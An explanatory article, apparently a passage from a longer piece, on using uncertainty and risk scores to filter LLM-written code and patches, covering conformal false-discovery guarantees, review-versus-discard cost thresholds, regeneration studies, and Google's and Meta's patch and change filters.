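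The method guarantees that, with at least 90% probability over the choice of calibration problems, the true false discovery rate is no higher than the total for the chosen threshold. If no threshold meets the target, the method returns the one with the lowest total it can find and reports that total.

With GPT-4o on problems from APPS, the method lowered the false discovery rate from 43.1% to 22.4% and kept 34% of the programs. For 1,000 problems, it would keep about 262 correct programs and 75 wrong ones, and withhold 356 wrong programs and 307 correct ones, which is more than half of the correct programs. By Kotte's formula, a perfect filter could have reached 22.4% by withholding 27% of the programs instead of 66%. Running all the kept programs would be worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong program were less than about 3.5 times the benefit of a correct one.

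A small calibration set makes the filter stricter. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's false discovery rate was already 20.7%, below the 30% target, but the method still withheld 84% of the programs on average because the benchmark's 164 problems were too few to rule out a rate above 30%. OpenROAD scripts would present the same difficulty. Six failures among 90 kept scripts is a rate of 6.7%, but that sample is too small to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10%. At the same failure rate, it would take about 240 kept scripts, with 16 failures.

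Jeong and colleagues also added their filter to other methods of improving code, including LDB, in which GPT-3.5 debugs a program by checking its execution step by step. On MBPP, the filter lowered LDB's false discovery rate from 44.2% to 14.2% and kept 66% of the programs. By Kotte's formula, even a perfect filter would have had to withhold 35% to reach that rate. This one withheld 34%, so it lost practically no correct programs.

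That near-perfect result depends on a different score, which was half the model's confidence and half the share of held-out tests that the program passed. A fuzzer made those tests from the known solution, as it did the tests that decided whether a program was correct. The score was therefore partly a second test-based verifier, which nobody could build for a new request without already having a solution. The APPS result is a better guide to what a confidence score can do alone.

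Both results count a program as correct if it passes most of the generated tests, at least 65% on APPS and at least 70% in the LDB experiment. The museum function that fails only at age 65 would easily count as correct. This leniency seems to have made little difference on these problems, since the error rate on APPS also fell from 43.6% to 22.7% by pass@1, which gives no credit for partly correct programs. But programs that have already passed a good verifier are more likely to be wrong on only a few inputs, and for them the definition could matter a great deal.

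The guarantee also assumes that future tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration problems. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't hold if the distribution shifts, for instance because users start asking for harder programs. The guarantee applies to the average error rate over all kept programs, so the rate for one kind of task can be much higher than the target if the rate for others is lower. If the filter is used after a verifier, the calibration set should contain only programs that have passed the verifier.

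### Reviewing, checking or abandoning withheld programs

Withholding a correct program loses its benefit unless someone finds out it is correct. Suppose a human reviewer always reaches the right verdict, and each review costs *R*. Review is better than running the program unchecked when *p* > *R*/*C*, and better than discarding it when *p* < 1 − *R*/*B*. With *C* = 9*B* and *R* = 0.3*B*, the engineer should run programs with less than a 3.3% chance of being wrong, discard those above 70%, and send the rest to review. The threshold for running a program unchecked is a third of what it was when the only alternative was to discard it.

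Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter most for the riskiest programs. If a reviewer approves every correct program but also a fifth of the wrong ones, review is worthwhile only when a program's chance of being wrong is between about 4% and 25%. Above 25%, the cost of review plus the harm from the wrong programs approved outweighs the benefit of the correct ones.

The same formulas apply to further automatic checks, such as running the program in a sandbox or comparing it with other programs written for the same task. These checks usually cost less than human review but miss more errors. Running the slower ones only on programs with high uncertainty scores can reduce the expense.

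Abandoning a program needs no further work, but it can stop the whole task if the task has several steps. The OpenROAD pipeline stops a multi-step task if it can't produce an acceptable script for one of the steps, because the later steps depend on the result. If a filter withheld 10% of scripts at each of five steps, and nobody reviewed or rewrote them, 41% of tasks would be left unfinished.

### Regenerating uncertain programs

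Another option is to have the model write a new program. This helps only if the new program is more likely to be correct than the one it replaces, and a high uncertainty score doesn't ensure that. Suppose a score flags 100 programs, mostly for hard tasks, and 40 of them are correct. If new attempts at the same tasks succeed 35% of the time, replacing all 100 leaves 35 correct. A score that identifies hard tasks can therefore be useless for deciding which programs to rewrite, even if it is good for deciding which to withhold. A call to a method that doesn't exist is a better reason to rewrite, because the fault is in the program and another attempt may well avoid it.

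*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) tested regeneration with three small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Each model first wrote a program by always choosing the most probable token. A probe on the model's internal activations then estimated its uncertainty. If the estimate was above a threshold, the model wrote new programs, choosing tokens with some randomness, until the estimate fell below it, up to five attempts.

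Regeneration lowered accuracy in five of six configurations. The abstract on the conference website (listed under Lalwani, Rakasi and colleagues) gives 11 of 12, but the paper's tables show only six configurations. The changes were small. Of the 31 HumanEval test problems, the three models solved three, one and one fewer after regeneration. Of the 155 BigCodeBench tasks, two models solved five and six fewer, and the weakest solved nine more. Rakasi and colleagues suggest that the probe often replaced correct programs with wrong ones. The results are a good reason not to expect such a weak signal to improve accuracy, but they don't establish that regeneration is generally harmful.

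In the same study, regenerating programs that failed their tests raised accuracy in all six configurations, by 6 to 26 percentage points. An increase was almost guaranteed, because the method replaced only failing programs and stopped when one passed all the tests. Rakasi and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores that take little compute are more useful for deciding when to run compute-intensive tests than for replacing them.

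Stronger models may benefit more. In *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, Almeida, Dasari and colleagues used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 as agents on SWE-rebench, a set of software engineering tasks. When uncertainty at a step was high, the agent retried that step instead of rewriting the whole program. The share of tasks solved rose by up to 15.6 percentage points, but the agents took 1.2 to 3 times as long.

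Three researchers worked on both studies, so the contrast probably reflects the experiments more than the researchers' outlook. The experiments used models of different strength. Another difference is that repeating an uncertain step early in a task can stop a mistake from spreading, and leaves earlier work intact. Some of the gain could also come from the extra attempts, regardless of which steps the agent repeated. Repeating the same number of randomly chosen steps would separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of choosing uncertain steps.

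When a model regenerates a program, it can be shown its previous attempt (self-repair) or not (blind resampling). *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that blind resampling outperformed self-repair in the small code models it tested. Both methods add attempts, and programs that pass only after many attempts tend to be less trustworthy.

### Filtering patches at Google

Companies already use filters of this kind on code changes. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes two that Google tested to spare its developers from reviewing bad patches. Before any repair, the first filter uses a language model to read the bug report and predict whether Google's repair agent will succeed. The agent skips the bug if the predicted probability of success is below 50%.

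The second filter checks finished patches. It first rejects any that do not build or that break existing tests. A language model then reads the bug report and the original code and describes what a correct fix should do. In a second call, the model compares the patch with this description and gives a yes-or-no verdict, and its token probabilities provide a confidence score.

Google tested both filters on 174 bugs reported by its staff. The agent wrote 20 patches for each, and a patch counted as successful if it passed a hidden test that reproduced the bug. The last two columns below follow from the published figures, assuming that a developer sees one patch for each remaining bug:

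| Filter | Bugs remaining | Success rate | Successful patches | Failed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 | 154 |
| Bug report only | 39 | 21% | 8 | 31 |
| Bug report and yes-or-no verdict | 33 | 29% | 10 | 23 |
| Bug report and top quarter by confidence | 25 | 35% | 9 | 16 |
| Bug report and top tenth by confidence | 12 | 53% | 6 | 6 |

The strictest setting spares developers 148 failed patches but loses about 14 successful ones. This is worthwhile if the effort wasted on reviewing a failed patch exceeds about a tenth of the value of a successful one. Most of the loss happens at the first filter, where the model reads the bug reports. The agent could fix 47 of the 174 bugs in at least one of its 20 attempts, but only about 17 of those 47 passed this filter.

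The experiment most relevant to an uncertainty score applied after a pass used 50 bugs found by sanitizers, tools that detect faults such as memory errors while a program runs. Each bug came with a test that reproduced it, so Google could discard every patch that failed the test before applying the confidence score. Among the patches that passed, 50% were correct on manual inspection. Keeping only the top tenth by confidence raised this to 62%, or to 65% with a version that read the agent's whole record and wrote no description of the fix.

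The gain varied by type of bug. For data races, in which parts of a program interfere by using the same data at the same time, the filter did no better than the reproduction test alone. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that a patch can remove the race by adding a lock but still be unacceptable, for example because it makes other parts of the program wait too long. Across all the bugs, a developer willing to look at four patches per bug did better without the confidence filter. At least one of four unfiltered patches was acceptable 74% of the time.

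### Risk scores at Meta

Meta uses the Diff Risk Score to decide which code changes can go into its products at sensitive times. The score, described in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), ranks changes by how likely they are to cause a serious incident for users. Changes go through human review and automated tests before release, so a change that causes an incident has wrongly passed both.

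The score in use at the time was a logistic regression on about a dozen features, such as the number of files changed and the author's experience with them. Abreu and colleagues also trained a language model on past changes that had or hadn't caused incidents. They compared the two on historical data at the three settings that Meta uses:

| Period | Riskiest changes held back | Incidents caught by regression | Incidents caught by the language model |
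|---|---|---|---|
| Weekends | 5% | 19% | 26% |
| Medium impact on users | 10% | 28% | 42% |
| High impact on users | 50% | 85% | 89% |

Meta's settings follow the cost threshold. During a busy shopping period, an incident affects more people, so *C* is higher and Meta holds back more changes. Even the language model misses about three quarters of incidents at the weekend setting, but it catches five times as many as holding back 5% of changes at random would.

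The developer of a blocked change can wait until the sensitive period ends, modify the change to lower its score, or ask a manager for an exception. Waiting is often the easiest option, but it doesn't help someone who needs a program immediately. The filter replaced a complete ban on changes for some teams, so its main benefit was allowing them to release some of their work. Meta (2025) reports that during one major event in 2024, developers released more than 10,000 changes that the ban would have stopped, with minimal effect on users.

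By 2026, Meta was also using the score to decide which changes could skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that combines the score with fixed rules and a review by a language model. The usual limit for AI-written changes is the safest 20% by risk score, or the safest 50% if they come from an approved set of instructions with a good record. The default for human-written changes is the safest 5%. Changes must also pass the other checks, and any that fail go to a human reviewer.

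The system limits the damage from mistakes as well as their number. Each set of AI instructions has a daily cap on changes and loses eligibility if it has caused an incident in the past 60 days. Approved AI changes take effect after a set delay, so a person can still stop them.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes, of which 331,720 went into the codebase. Developers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the incident rate was a fiftieth as high. Those comparisons are weak evidence of how good the automatic review is, because RADAR selects changes that are already unlikely to cause trouble, such as removing unused code. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the changes were not randomly assigned.

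They also report that the incident rate stayed low after Meta relaxed one limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. However, they give one pair of safety figures for all 535,290 changes, combining those made before and after the switch, which could hide a rise in incidents among the newly admitted changes. Sending a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers would show how many faults the automatic route misses.
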